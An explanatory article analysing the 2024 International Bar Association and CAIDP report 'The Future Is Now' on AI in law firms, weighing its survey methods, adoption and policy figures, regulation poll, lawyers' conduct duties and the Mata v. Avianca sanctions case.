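# "The Future is Now": the 2024 International Bar Association and CAIDP report on AI and the legal profession

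## Who made the report, and how

*The Future Is Now* (2024), by the International Bar Association (IBA) and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), examines how artificial intelligence is affecting law firms, the conduct rules that bind lawyers, and the law on AI itself. The IBA is a London-based body of lawyers, law firms, bar associations and law societies. CAIDP is a policy and human rights network in Washington. The IBA's president introduced the study as the association's first comprehensive report on AI. Its evidence, mostly from spring 2024, comes from a questionnaire to IBA members, interviews at large firms, a separate poll of IBA committees, and a review of existing ethics rules and AI guidance for lawyers.

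### The two organisations

The IBA was founded in 1947, soon after the United Nations. Its first members were all bar associations and law societies, the bodies that lawyers in a country or region belong to and that in many places also write and enforce their conduct rules. Individual lawyers and firms joined later, according to *About the IBA*. By 2024 it had members in more than 170 countries, including 190 bars and law societies, 200 firms and more than 80,000 individual lawyers, according to *The Future Is Now*. The IBA does not license or discipline lawyers, but it has a set of conduct principles that national bars can draw on when they write their own rules. Its recommendations on AI are not binding.

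The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) is much younger, a charity that has held American tax-exempt status only since December 2021. It assesses national AI policies, trains people for work in the field and publishes a yearly index called *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*. It also does advocacy, and its stated goals include support for two new legal frameworks, the European Union's general law on AI (the AI Act) and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights. In March 2023 it asked the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, to halt further commercial deployment of GPT, the model behind the chatbot ChatGPT, until its maker OpenAI had safeguards in place. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* (Meyer, 2023) described the filing as part of a coordinated pushback by civil society groups in the United States and Europe.

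Marc Rotenberg, CAIDP's founder and executive director, directed the IBA project. Georgetown Law lists him as a co-founder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center and as an adviser on AI policy to the IBA, the Council of Europe, the OECD and UNESCO, among others.

CAIDP, the IBA's partner, already had a firm view on how strictly governments should regulate AI, one of the questions the project would put to lawyers. That is some reason to read the numbers separately from the commentary around them, but not to distrust the answers, which came from IBA people rather than CAIDP staff. The two bodies were still connected after the project ended. By 2026, CAIDP's board included Almudena Arpón de Mendívil, the IBA president who started the project.

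### Why a lawyers' association took up AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a generative AI system, in November 2022. Generative AI learns from existing text, images or other data how to produce new material of the same sort. The kind that matters most to lawyers is the large language model, which has learned from very large amounts of text to write a reply to whatever a user types. To the IBA and CAIDP, it was new for a widely available technology to write and do research at a level approaching that of trained lawyers.

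It could also hallucinate, which means producing a fluent but false statement. In legal work, the typical example is a citation to a judgment that no court ever gave. By mid-2023, a New York court had sanctioned lawyers over such citations.

Firms therefore worried that if they held back from using AI, competitors might do the same work more cheaply and take their clients, and perhaps their recruits. But using it risked errors, biased output and problems with their professional duties, since the conduct rules weren't written with such tools in mind. Governments were also drafting AI laws, which lawyers would have to help clients comply with.

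The IBA had also heard about AI from some of its members. In June 2023, two former IBA presidents, David Rivkin and Michael Reynolds, met representatives of leading law firms and in-house counsel (lawyers whom companies employ directly) in London and New York to list the profession's most pressing problems for the next five years. The list had seven problems, and the participants consistently put AI first, according to the International Bar Association's *IBA publishes for the first time a legal agenda* (2023).

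When the association advertised the report's launch a year later, in *Morning Keynote Address* (2024), it wrote that "IBA members" had identified AI as the profession's number one challenge. That claim probably comes from the same meetings. If so, those members were mostly from big firms and company legal departments, and a sole practitioner might well have ranked the profession's challenges differently. The IBA also wrote in the notice that it had started the project to "reduce the anxiety" around AI.

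### From Paris to Mexico City

Arpón de Mendívil, a partner at the Madrid firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo, was IBA president in 2023 and 2024, as the association announced in *Spain’s Almudena Arpón de Mendívil has assumed the presidency of the IBA* (2023). She made AI one of her priorities and announced an AI Task Force at the annual conference in Paris in autumn 2023. The keynote speaker there, Zack Kass, formerly of OpenAI, told delegates that firms that did not adopt AI would be left behind. *IBA 2023*, the Global Legal Post's report of the speech, said that AI had worried many lawyers over the past year.

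The IBA says on its web page *Artificial intelligence and technology* (2024) that the law-firm part of the work began in the middle of 2023, which was before Paris. The president of the American Bar Association set up a similar task force in August 2023 (American Bar Association, 2024).

The Task Force had less than a year to deliver, because the report was due by the next annual conference, in Mexico City in September 2024, the last of Arpón de Mendívil's term. Both surveys went out in early April 2024 and closed on 8 May, giving members about five weeks to answer. On 24 May the law-firm group shared its initial findings with IBA officers at the mid-year leadership meetings in Bucharest, in a session the association listed under *By invitation only* (2024). Work on the text apparently went on into September, since the list of resources at the back gives 5 September as the access date for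 some web pages. The launch followed on 19 September, with Rotenberg as guest speaker, as the IBA recorded in *IBA and CAIDP release groundbreaking report The Future is Now* (2024). This was a little over four months after the surveys closed, and the whole schedule was quick for a worldwide exercise.

The Task Force had four stated aims:

- to give IBA members and the wider profession credible guidance on AI, both legal and practical;
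- to position the IBA as a leader on the legal issues and enhance its profile;
- to carry out the IBA's strategic plan, which covers safeguarding the profession's core values, improving what members get and educating them on developments that affect their practice;
- to engage with members.

In its second aim, the association is unusually frank about wanting the report to improve its own standing. Many professional bodies want this from their publications but don't write it down. The main text uses the word "leader" and the appendix uses the milder "significant player", but both express the same wish.

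Arpón de Mendívil led the project with Claudio Visco, then the IBA's vice-president and by June 2026 its president (Dino, 2026, *International Bar Association launches AI Institute*). Rotenberg, from CAIDP, ran it with support from Natalia Alarcón Rueda. Some IBA pages list Rotenberg as chair of the Task Force, but the report lists him as "project director". Nearly everyone who gathered the evidence came from the IBA. Everyone else on the Task Force held an IBA post: the leaders of its working groups, the chair of one of the IBA's main sections, the two co-chairs of the Human Rights Law Committee and the head of the association's policy research unit.

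### The earlier committee report

The Task Force could draw on an existing guide to the law. The IBA's Alternative and New Law Business Structures Committee had already compiled *Guidelines and Regulations to Provide Insights on Public Policies* (2024), which describes the rules on AI as a professional tool country by country. Law firms contributed the chapters, which cover how each country defines AI, which AI tools exist for legal services there, and what general or sector-specific regulation applies.

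The guide covers 36 jurisdictions, from Argentina to the United States, and has a chapter on multilateral organisations. The IBA's second edition, from September 2024, is 331 pages long. The committee intends to update the guide every two years.

The two projects shared a subject and some of the same people. Sönke Lund, who chaired the Task Force's group on law firms, had until recently co-chaired the committee, and the group's vice-chair, Derya Durlu Gürzumar, ran the committee's own AI working group. The committee described each country's rules. The Task Force was to look for principles that should apply everywhere, and to add evidence from lawyers about their own practice and opinions, which the guide lacked.

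### Three working groups, three kinds of evidence

Each working group came from a different part of the IBA and chose its own method, so percentages from different groups cannot be compared as if they came from one survey of the same people.

| Evidence | Working group and chair | Source | Answers | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member questionnaire | AI and the legal profession (Sönke Lund) | All IBA members | 333 | How do law firms use and govern AI, and what do they expect it to change? |
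| Interviews | AI and the legal profession (Sönke Lund) | Heads of AI at larger law firms | Up to 15 | How does the firm use generative AI, and with what effect? |
| Committee poll | Regulating AI (Lawrence Teh) | Representatives of IBA committees and regional fora | 61 | How should governments regulate AI? |
| Conduct-rule review | AI and best practices (Steven Richman) | Existing ethics rules and AI guidance for lawyers | None (a reading of documents) | Are the current conduct rules enough? |

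Teh's group belonged to the Legal Practice Division, which contains the IBA's committees on particular fields of law. The group's task was to recommend high-level principles to regulators and lawmakers. Steven Cohen of the New York firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, the group's vice-chair, told the audience in Mexico City that they had at first considered drafting model AI regulations. They dropped the idea "pretty quickly" because the field was changing too fast, the committee had to be realistic about its own expertise, and there was little sense in competing with the European Union. It seemed more useful to find out what the membership thought, Cohen explained in the International Bar Association's *Showcase session* (2024).

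Each committee had to appoint one representative to fill in a short form, designed to take about eight minutes, so "the membership" is too broad a term for the people surveyed. The group received 61 responses, about 79 per cent of the roughly 77 it expected. That is a good response rate, but the respondents were delegates of IBA bodies, and it is unclear whether they consulted their committees before answering.

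Richman's group came from the Bar Issues Commission, the part of the IBA that deals with the concerns of its member bars. The group had members from about a dozen countries, among them Fiji, Nigeria, Colombia and Denmark, and included the chief executive of the Law Society of England and Wales and the secretary-general of the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe. They had to decide whether existing rules of professional conduct were sufficient or needed minor changes, so they collected what bars in various jurisdictions had already issued on AI and reviewed the IBA's own principles.

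The IBA and CAIDP acknowledge that this review was not exhaustive. Their executive summary attributes its results to a "survey of IBA members", which looks like a mistake, because their description of the method covers collecting other bars' guidance and mentions no questionnaire.

Lund's group produced most of the statistics. It worked under the Section on Public and Professional Interest, which handles matters common to the whole profession. It studied only law firms, leaving in-house lawyers, judges, universities and young lawyers as a group for a later project. The group sent its questionnaire to every IBA member and also contacted some member firms directly, particularly those regarded as leaders in AI. It then interviewed the people in charge of AI at some of the larger firms and read what international bodies, universities and legal publishers had written on the subject.

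The association's programme for the *IBA Annual Conference Mexico City 2024* (2024) described the result as data from over 300 law firms in more than 75 jurisdictions. That is broad coverage, but it averages only about four respondents per jurisdiction.

One of the group's sixteen members had a commercial interest in the subject. Martijn Lesterhuis co-founded Saga, which sells lawyers an AI platform and training in how to use it, as Saga's *Lessons from the IBA report on the impact of AI* (2024) shows. The IBA and CAIDP list Lesterhuis only as a member of the Law Firm Management Committee. One vendor among sixteen members is unlikely to have skewed the questionnaire answers, but the report should probably have disclosed the affiliation.

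## AI use in law firms: the questionnaire and interviews

Lund's working group wanted to know how far law firms had adopted AI and how they expected it to affect their business. The group's percentages come from the questionnaire. The interviews with heads of AI at larger firms, held in April and May 2024, mostly help to explain those figures.

### Who answered

The 333 respondents were about 0.4 per cent of the IBA's 80,000 individual lawyers. Members chose whether to reply, and a lawyer whose firm had just bought an AI tool had more reason to do so than one who had never used ChatGPT. This matters more than the small number of replies, because a random sample of 333 members, all of whom replied, would probably have produced overall percentages within five or six points of the truth.

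The IBA and CAIDP write that the group contacted member firms directly, particularly leaders in AI, to "explore their responses", which sounds like a follow-up with firms that had already answered. If the contact also persuaded some of the AI leaders to take part, it would have raised the adoption figures further.

The appendix lists the questions from the separate poll of IBA committees but not those from the member questionnaire, so it is hard to know what counted as "using AI". A footnote defines AI broadly, as techniques that automate human perception and decision-making, which would cover the document-review software that some firms had before ChatGPT. It is also unclear whether two lawyers from the same firm could both answer, although the report counts respondents as firms.

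### How many firms used AI, and for what

Of the 333 respondents, 210 (63 per cent) were law firms that used AI. Most of these were in Europe or the United States or had offices in several countries. Every firm with more than 500 lawyers used AI, while 68 per cent of firms with between one and 100 lawyers did not.

The IBA and CAIDP do not give the number of firms in each size band, but their other figures limit how many could have been small. At most 123 respondents were small firms without AI, because the other 210 used it. If those 123 were 68 per cent of the small firms, the sample had about 181 small firms, of which about 58 used AI. The remaining 152 AI users must then have had more than 100 lawyers. If the sample had fewer small firms, more of the AI users would have been larger firms. So more than 70 per cent of the AI users had over 100 lawyers.

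Most law firms are much smaller than that. In England and Wales, sole practitioners and firms with at most four partners and £400,000 in turnover make up 48 per cent of all firms, according to the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Sole practitioners' and small firms' use of technology and innovation* (2025). The IBA's 63 per cent therefore mostly describes big firms. For an ordinary firm, 32 per cent is a better guide, though even that is probably too high given who was likely to answer the questionnaire.

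The American Bar Association's 2024 technology survey had a similar result. The ABA Journal reported that 30 per cent of responding lawyers used AI, with the share rising from 18 per cent of those working alone to 46 per cent at firms of 100 or more. These are shares of lawyers rather than firms, which is probably why the IBA's figure for the biggest firms is so much higher. A firm of 600 can truthfully report that it uses AI when one department has a licence and most of its lawyers have never used it.

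Firms used AI mainly for back-office work, marketing, business development and knowledge management. More than a hundred used it to draft newsletters and social media posts or to generate logos. Some also used it for client work such as legal research, contract drafting and searching documents for litigation, and this was more common in larger firms. The vast majority did not use it to predict or cite arguments for court filings.

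For client work, most firms were still only testing generative AI. Some were producing first drafts with Harvey, an AI product for lawyers, and building collections of prompts. Others were developing language models that could use the firm's own data. They had tried many vendors and found that different models gave different answers to the same question. Hallucinations were still a concern. Clients typically refused to let firms use their data to train AI, and firms tended to put confidentiality ahead of any extra revenue.

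The executive summary nonetheless opens its findings with "widespread AI adoption", qualified by "regional and size disparities". "Widespread" is fair for large firms, if adoption means that somebody in the firm uses AI for something, but most small firms had not started. Nor is "widespread" accurate for generative AI in client work, which is what most people probably picture when they read that lawyers have adopted AI.

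### How many firms had an AI policy

An AI policy is a firm's written internal rules on which AI tools people may use and how. "The Future is Now" reports that of the 210 firms using AI, 91 had a policy and 21 did not. These add up to 112, which leaves 98 firms unaccounted for. The published answers to some of the other yes-or-no questions do not add up either.

| Question | Yes | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
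| Does the firm have an AI policy? | 91 | 21 | 112 |
| Does it have a dedicated AI team? | 114 | 117 | 231 |
| Has it considered the liability risks of advertising its use of AI? | 139 | 71 | 210 |
| Has it invested in new technology without a matching advertising strategy? | 142 | 68 | 210 |

The report gives answers about policies for only 112 of the 210 firms that use AI. Of those 112, 81 per cent have a policy, which is 43 per cent of all 210. Depending on how many of the other 98 had one, the true share among the AI users could be anywhere from 43 to 90 per cent.

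The lower end seems more likely. All 210 firms apparently answered both questions about advertising, so it would be odd if nearly half had skipped the one about policies. Perhaps they could choose a third answer, such as "in preparation" or "don't know", which the report left out. A firm still drafting its policy doesn't have one yet, so in that case 43 per cent would be about right.

The answers about AI teams total 231, which is more than the number of firms using AI but fewer than the number of respondents. Some firms that did not use AI may have answered, or some firms may have answered twice. About half of those that answered had a team, but it is unclear which firms answered.

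The advertising figures add up, but they are hard to interpret. The IBA and CAIDP conclude from them that firms hesitate to advertise their AI because they fear liability. A firm could equally have decided that the risk was small, or seen no reason to tell clients that it uses AI to write its newsletter. The last question also covers both investment and advertising, so a "no" might come from a firm that had not invested or from one that had invested and advertised.

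All the firms interviewed had an AI policy, and they said that writing one was among the first things they did before adopting AI. Their policies made lawyers responsible for whatever they produced with AI, often because clients insisted on it. Several firms also had staff sign a statement about the policy. The interviews show what such policies contain but not how common they are, because a firm with a head of AI is very likely to have an AI policy.

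### Jobs, fees and training

More than 80 per cent of respondents accepted that generative AI would require changes in how firms are organised and run, and 74 per cent believed that the full implementation of AI could replace certain roles in their firms. The second finding is weaker than it sounds, because "full implementation" has no date and the roles need not be lawyers' roles. A respondent could have agreed while expecting AI to replace only one administrative post in 2040.

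Respondents expected AI to affect junior lawyers most. Fifty-one per cent predicted a significant impact on junior associates and 47 per cent on younger lawyers, compared with 15 per cent for senior associates and 11 per cent for partners. This is probably because juniors do much of the research, first drafting and document review that firms were testing AI on. These figures are not forecasts of job losses, since an impact can be good or bad.

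The IBA and CAIDP warn that AI could weaken the training of junior lawyers. A junior who reads hundreds of contracts learns what a bad one looks like, and a senior lawyer needs that knowledge to check the work of others, including AI. If juniors only review what AI has written, the firm may later lack people who can review it properly. The IBA and CAIDP also warn that firms may lose talented people if the job shrinks to checking AI's work, and they advise firms to keep teaching the basics.

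The worry is reasonable, but the effect would take years to appear, so nobody could have measured it in 2024. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (June 2026) concluded from a survey of more than 700 lawyers that AI was not eroding skills. That is mildly reassuring, but many of those lawyers presumably trained before the tools existed, and the worry is about people who start their careers with them.

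Most of the interviewed firms required staff to take training before using AI or joining a pilot. Firms that prioritised training reported fewer concerns about AI, and the IBA and CAIDP infer that training builds trust. That may be true, but firms that already like AI are also more willing to pay for training. Few firms in the wider group of respondents had training programmes, though the report gives no percentage.

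If AI cuts a ten-hour job to six hours, a firm that charges by the hour loses four hours of income. With a fixed or value-based fee, it can keep some of the gain. All the firms, probably meaning all those interviewed, expected to move towards such fees. They also expected to add technology surcharges and to discuss with clients how to share the savings, because they wanted to avoid a race to the bottom on price.

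Most small American firms had not changed their pricing because of AI by 2026. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers*, a round-up of industry surveys, cites a survey by the software company Clio in which this was true of 86 per cent of sole practitioners and 78 per cent of small firms. In another survey, by the legal technology company 8am, only 6 per cent of respondents said that clients were explicitly pushing for lower costs linked to AI. The IBA's interviewees worked at larger firms, where clients may have more power to bargain, so their forecast could still prove right for those firms.

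### Would large firms refuse to sell their tools?

The IBA and CAIDP also argue that only large firms can afford to develop their own AI tools. Such a firm could sell its tools to companies' in-house legal teams, a market in which "currently there are no providers offering solutions", or to smaller law firms, which would probably come to depend on it. Or it might refuse to sell to other firms, to protect its lead. The IBA and CAIDP think that such a refusal deserves serious consideration under competition law, since it could harm small and medium-sized firms.

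The claim about providers was already wrong in 2024. In December 2023, the law firm Allen & Overy launched ContractMatrix, a contract-drafting tool created with Microsoft and Harvey. Five large clients had agreed terms to start in January, according to Allen & Overy's *A&O launches SaaS partnership with Microsoft and Harvey* (2023). A month earlier, Marc Hilber, a partner at the German firm Oppenhoff, told the IBA's magazine for in-house lawyers that his firm let clients use its automation tools free of charge. The report lists that article, In-House Perspective's *AI generates a step change*, among its resources.

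The IBA and CAIDP may have meant that no provider met the particular needs of in-house teams, but they do not say so, and they name Harvey as a vendor a few pages earlier. Specialist companies have since entered the market. Bloomberg Law's *AI Feeds Demand for Shared Client, Outside Counsel Work Space* mentions one of them, GC AI, a startup that makes software for corporate legal departments.

There is evidence on both sides about whether large firms would refuse to sell. In 2025 Allen & Overy's successor, A&O Shearman, announced with Harvey a set of AI agents (systems that carry out a task in several steps) for work such as loan review and antitrust filings. The two planned to sell them to clients and to other law firms, with A&O Shearman taking a share of the revenue. Other big firms have also opened their tools to outsiders, including Cooley, which offered one to startups for free. But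 Helen Fan, a consultant on AI for law firms, said that most firms were afraid either of clients using AI or of licensing "their own secret sauce to their peers". Both the examples and the quotation are in the ABA Journal's *Should law firms share AI tools with their clients and peers?*

Even if many firms did refuse, they might not break any law. A business can normally choose its customers. In the European Union, a refusal to supply is generally an abuse only if the supplier is dominant in its market, and courts have usually also asked whether rivals could manage without the product. No law firm is obviously dominant in legal AI, and a small firm can buy tools from Microsoft or Thomson Reuters instead. The questionnaire does not fit the argument especially well either, because firms with 101 to 500 practitioners, rather than the very largest, led in developing their own tools.

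Price is probably the more serious problem for small firms. According to the legal technology site LawSites, the American Bar Association's task force on AI warned in December 2025 of a growing divide between firms that could afford secure AI systems and firms that could not. The task force blamed licensing costs, infrastructure and a shortage of technical staff, and a competition authority could do little about most of these.

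### What other surveys found

The IBA's Future of Legal Services Commission ran another survey at almost the same time, between May and July 2024, asking lawyers about the main challenges facing the profession. About three quarters of the 255 respondents were from law firms, and most of those were partners, according to the Global Legal Post's *Legal sector is still unprepared for AI, IBA report highlights*. Respondents expected AI to have a limited impact in the short term, so the commission described it as "next year's problem" in the minds of many lawyers. The International Bar Association's *AI requires greater attention from the legal sector* (2025) repeated the phrase, which is the commission's summary and apparently not an answer that lawyers chose.

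Five months after "The Future is Now", the International Bar Association reported that its lawyers expected the change to come the next year. The two findings are compatible, since a firm that uses AI for newsletters and is still testing it for client work can reasonably expect little to change in the coming months. The contrast is still a little awkward for the association, especially as Soledad Atienza and Christopher Howard worked on both projects. The Global Legal Post's *AI takes over from talent attraction as legal profession's top priority* reported that AI had become the profession's top priority by the commission's 2025 survey, although lawyers felt less ready for it than for other challenges.

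Use of AI has risen a lot since the IBA's questionnaire. The clearest evidence comes from Texas, where 30 per cent of attorneys surveyed used AI in 2024 and 62 per cent in 2026, according to the State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026). In 2025, all 40 firms with at least 500 attorneys that gave details to Bloomberg Law used AI tools made for lawyers, according to its *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026).

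The International Legal Technology Association, a professional body for people who run technology at law firms, surveyed nearly 600 firms in 2025. Eighty per cent were using or exploring generative AI, including all firms with 700 or more attorneys and 63 per cent of those with 50 or fewer. "Exploring" is a broad category, and technology managers are not typical of the profession. Most of the use was still in pilots. According to Law360's *Law Firms Embrace AI, But Full Deployment Remains Rare*, 71 per cent of the firms with Harvey were only testing it.

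Small firms in England and Wales were much further behind. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Research findings* from its 2025 study reported that only 12 per cent of them used generative AI and 14 per cent used AI automation. The researchers surveyed 138 sole practitioners and small firms, nearly two thirds of whom worked alone, after inviting about 4,000 by email and advertising in the regulator's newsletter. As in the IBA's survey, respondents chose to take part, but this survey covered everything from accounting software to electronic signatures, so AI enthusiasts had less reason to come forward. The results are good evidence that the gap between large and small firms was not just a product of the IBA's sample.

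Clio's figure for American sole practitioners in 2026 was much higher, at 71 per cent. The difference may be partly due to the later date, the country, and the kind of lawyer who answers a software company's survey.

AI policies have spread more slowly than the tools. Law360 reported that 48 per cent of firms in the technology association's survey had an official policy that allowed only approved generative AI tools. LawSites' *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) covers 8am's autumn 2025 survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals, in which nearly seven in ten used generative AI for work but most firms had no formal policy. The North Carolina Bar Association noted that only 9 per cent said their firm had a written policy and enforced it. Compared with these later results, the IBA's 43 per cent looks plausible for 2024, but 81 per cent looks much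 too high.

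## Rules for AI and for lawyers: the committee poll and the review of conduct codes

A law firm's AI policy has to fit both the laws that governments write on AI and the conduct rules that bars and courts write and can use to discipline lawyers. Teh's group polled IBA committees on how governments should regulate AI. Richman's group read existing conduct rules and guidance to see whether they were enough.

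### How strictly should governments regulate AI?

Sixty-one committees and regional forums took part in the poll, with one vote each. The central question offered five answers, from "exhaustive regulation" to "no regulation". The IBA and CAIDP give percentages for three of them, which can be converted into numbers of votes if all 61 answered.

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive regulation | 48% | about 29 |
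| Moderate regulation | 30% | about 18 |
| Light-touch regulation | 16% | about 10 |
| Exhaustive or no regulation | the rest | about 4 |

The appendix has no definitions of these labels, so one respondent's "comprehensive" law might have been another's "moderate" one.

According to the International Bar Association, Cohen said at the launch that most people favoured moderate or comprehensive regulation. That is right, since about 47 of the 61 representatives did. The representatives clearly wanted some AI law, but they were split on how much, with 29 choosing comprehensive regulation and about 28 choosing moderate or light-touch regulation.

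The Task Force's leaders didn't all agree either. Rotenberg told the same audience that competition between AI companies was a race to the bottom on safety, so markets would make the problems worse. Cohen asked why markets would fail with AI if they had worked for the internet.

The executive summary describes the 48 per cent as "almost half" of "the IBA", in favour of comprehensive regulation "that also enables innovation and technology adoption". That last phrase was not in the answer respondents chose. It seems to come from the commentary, where the IBA and CAIDP take the low support for exhaustive regulation as a possible sign that respondents favoured innovation. This is a generous reading, since the second-strictest of the five answers received the most votes.

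The 29 people were also not almost half of the IBA, which has more than 80,000 individual lawyers. Each committee had one vote, whatever its size. The high response rate makes the poll good evidence about the representatives of IBA committees and fora, but they are not a sample of lawyers in general, and lawyers who had never joined the IBA could not take part.

The poll did have one advantage over an ordinary survey, because its respondents came from many fields of law. One question was which aspects of AI regulation mattered most in the respondent's own field. The IBA and CAIDP published no breakdown by field, so readers can't tell whether, say, intellectual property lawyers wanted something different from corporate lawyers.

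### What the respondents cared about

Respondents also rated three qualities of AI regulation on a scale from "extremely important" to "not important". The figures were 57 per cent for consistency, 51 per cent for coherence and 30 per cent for stability, which are probably the shares who gave each quality the top rating. The IBA and CAIDP write that 57 per cent considered consistency "the most important characteristic", but that can't be literally true if 51 per cent said the same of coherence.

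If so, many of the other 70 per cent may still have thought stability very important. The IBA and CAIDP plausibly infer from its low score that lawyers accept that AI rules will have to change with the technology. The high scores for consistency and coherence are unsurprising, since many IBA members work across borders and have to deal with conflicting national rules.

Data privacy and security ranked first among regulatory goals with 66 per cent, followed by ethical guidelines (63), transparency and accountability (61) and bias and fairness (50). The gap between first and third is about three people, so the order of the top three means little.

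The summary also names alignment, meaning that the output of AI systems should match human intentions, as a "key concern". But the chapter on the poll does not report this as a finding, and alignment was not among the ten goals that respondents rated. The closest matches are "safety and reliability", a goal for which the IBA and CAIDP give no percentage, and "human-centred design", which some respondents mentioned in comments. The appendix lists only eight of the poll's ten questions, so alignment may have come up in answers to the other two. But without a number or a quotation, there is no good reason to treat it as a result.

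Sixty-nine per cent of respondents, or about 42 people, answered "no" when asked if they were aware of AI regulations currently affecting their practice. The IBA and CAIDP treat this as a lack of knowledge, and suggest that the IBA could build a dashboard of AI laws around the world. But well-informed lawyers would also have answered "no" if no AI rule yet affected their work, which was probably common in spring 2024. The poll closed on 8 May, before the EU's AI Act, which is dated 13 June. The main American measure, an executive order of October 2023, dealt with federal agencies and AI companies, so it covered few law firms.

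### Explainability and contestability

Poll respondents rated "explainability and interpretability" lower than the IBA and CAIDP had expected from lawyers, who are used to arguing from evidence, but they ranked continuous monitoring and evaluation highly. The IBA and CAIDP suggest that respondents might accept AI that works without explanation, as long as it functions safely and people keep testing and controlling it.

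The gap may be smaller than it looks. The report gives no percentage for explainability, but "transparency and accountability", which partly overlaps with it, scored 61 per cent. Respondents who had already given that goal the top rating may have seen little need to rate explainability as highly.

The IBA's "institutional view" is that lawmakers should build every AI law around explainability, though it thinks "contestability" is the more exact term. A system is explainable if people can find out why it reached a particular result. Contestability means that a person affected by an automated decision can challenge it effectively. The IBA argues that people need reasons to understand and trust a result, and that they must be able to contest an adverse decision, particularly one about fundamental rights. If the system is a "black box" and nobody can see how it works, it is hard to hold anyone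 accountable for what it does.

Explanation and contestability are connected, but contestability seems the better principle for a law to start from. If a computer system refuses someone a visa, an explanation helps the applicant see what to dispute, but it is of little use if no official can change the result. An applicant who can get an official to decide the case afresh has a real remedy, even if nobody learns why the system refused.

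It is less clear how this became the view of the whole association. The IBA and CAIDP cite only one source for it, a 2022 article by Rotenberg about a European court judgment on airline passenger data. The view may have come more from CAIDP than from the IBA's members.

In a short chapter on the rule of law, the IBA and CAIDP write that opaque systems are "at odds with the legal profession" if nobody can replicate, trace, contest or prove their results, because lawyers seek the truth through open proceedings. In their view, the foundation of law is that people make the decisions and answer for them. They want impact assessments before anyone deploys an AI system for legal tasks, and throughout its use. They also oppose allowing systems that breach international human rights standards, such as systems for social scoring or mass surveillance.

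Even if the reasons in a human judge's decision are not what really moved the judge, a higher court can check them and overturn the result, so the parties can still contest it. The chapter's argument rests on principle, not on the surveys. The chapter also accepts that AI may reduce the workload of courts and the cost of legal help. At the launch, Shirley Pouget, co-chair of the IBA's Human Rights Law Committee, said that lawyers who use AI or advise on it should also provide a remedy, through a grievance mechanism, for people it harms.

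### What the conduct rules already covered

Richman's group found that the jurisdictions that had addressed lawyers' use of AI mostly came back to the same seven duties:

- competence, which includes understanding a tool well enough to use it properly;
- confidentiality, which a lawyer may breach by typing a client's information into a chatbot;
- supervision, which means checking AI's work as one would check a junior's;
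- communication with the client;
- honesty, especially towards courts;
- independence;
- proper costs and fees, which become an issue when AI does in minutes what used to take hours.

Some bars had not covered all seven duties, and some had added others. Most of the sources came from common-law countries such as the United States and Australia, and Richman told the launch audience that the group would look at more civil-law countries next. Some of the sources were not conduct rules. A memo from Japan's Ministry of Justice, for example, was about whether AI contract review counts as legal practice. The IBA and CAIDP also report that people "on all continents" recognise the ethical issues, but they base this on a sampling of blogs and commentary, and the one example they cite is from a South African law firm.

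The finding is still believable because the duties are old and general. It is unlikely, for example, that any bar has exempted lawyers who use AI from the duty of confidentiality. But bars that agree on a heading such as "communication" can disagree about what a lawyer must do, and the review rarely goes into that detail.

Because the executive summary mistakenly refers to a survey of members, a reader might conclude that the IBA had asked its members about these duties and that they had agreed.

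The IBA had already changed its own conduct principles on 25 May 2024, when it approved Explanatory Note 9.2, a new commentary on the principle of competence, according to Bana (2025). Under this note, lawyers should be competent in using technology relevant to their practice, on a "spectrum" from electronic communications to AI. They should also "aim to be conscious" of its opportunities, risks and ethical challenges, a mild requirement that would be hard to breach.

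The IBA and CAIDP questioned whether technological competence was enough, since generative AI goes well beyond email and keyword searches. They suggested further commentary, or possibly a new principle on matters such as costs and communication with clients. They left some practical problems open, such as how a bar would measure the technical knowledge a lawyer needs while the tools keep changing.

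### Mata v. Avianca and Opinion 512

The best-known failure came in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, used ChatGPT to research the response, which cited several judgments that ChatGPT had made up. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the response without reading any of the cases.

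Avianca's lawyers told the court in March 2023 that they could not find most of the cases. In April the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered LoDuca to produce them, and LoDuca filed excerpts from the fakes. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Castel (2023) called the legal analysis in one of them "gibberish". LoDuca's side did not begin to admit the truth until 25 May.

Judge Castel wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that existing rules made lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, because they had consciously avoided the truth and made misleading statements to the court. He added that the record would have looked quite different if they had told the truth early. The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000, and the lawyers had to write to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the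 author of a fake opinion, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

The IBA and CAIDP cite the case as one that shook public confidence in lawyers' use of AI. It is also evidence on the question Richman's group had to answer, because Castel punished the lawyers under the ordinary federal rule on court filings, without needing a special rule on AI.

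The American Bar Association took a similar approach in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, less than two months before the IBA launched its report. In it, the association explains how its model conduct rules, which most American states have adopted in some form, apply to generative AI. The opinion covers competence, confidentiality, communication, honesty towards courts, supervision and fees, and bases all these duties on rules that already existed.

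### Whom does a lawyer have to tell?

The most demanding duty in the executive summary is that lawyers should tell their clients when they have used AI, what type they used and how much they used it. The summary lists no exceptions, so taken literally, the duty would apply to a lawyer who checked a single date with a search engine that has AI built in.

Opinion 512 is less strict, and whether a lawyer has to tell the client about using AI depends on the facts. A lawyer must answer truthfully if the client asks, and must get informed consent before putting the client's information into a tool that may learn from it. The lawyer should also consult the client if AI will influence a significant decision in the case or affects the fee. Otherwise, disclosure may be unnecessary.

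The State Bar of California has since proposed something similar. Its *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would make the duty depend on factors such as how new the technology is, what risks it carries and how sophisticated the client is.

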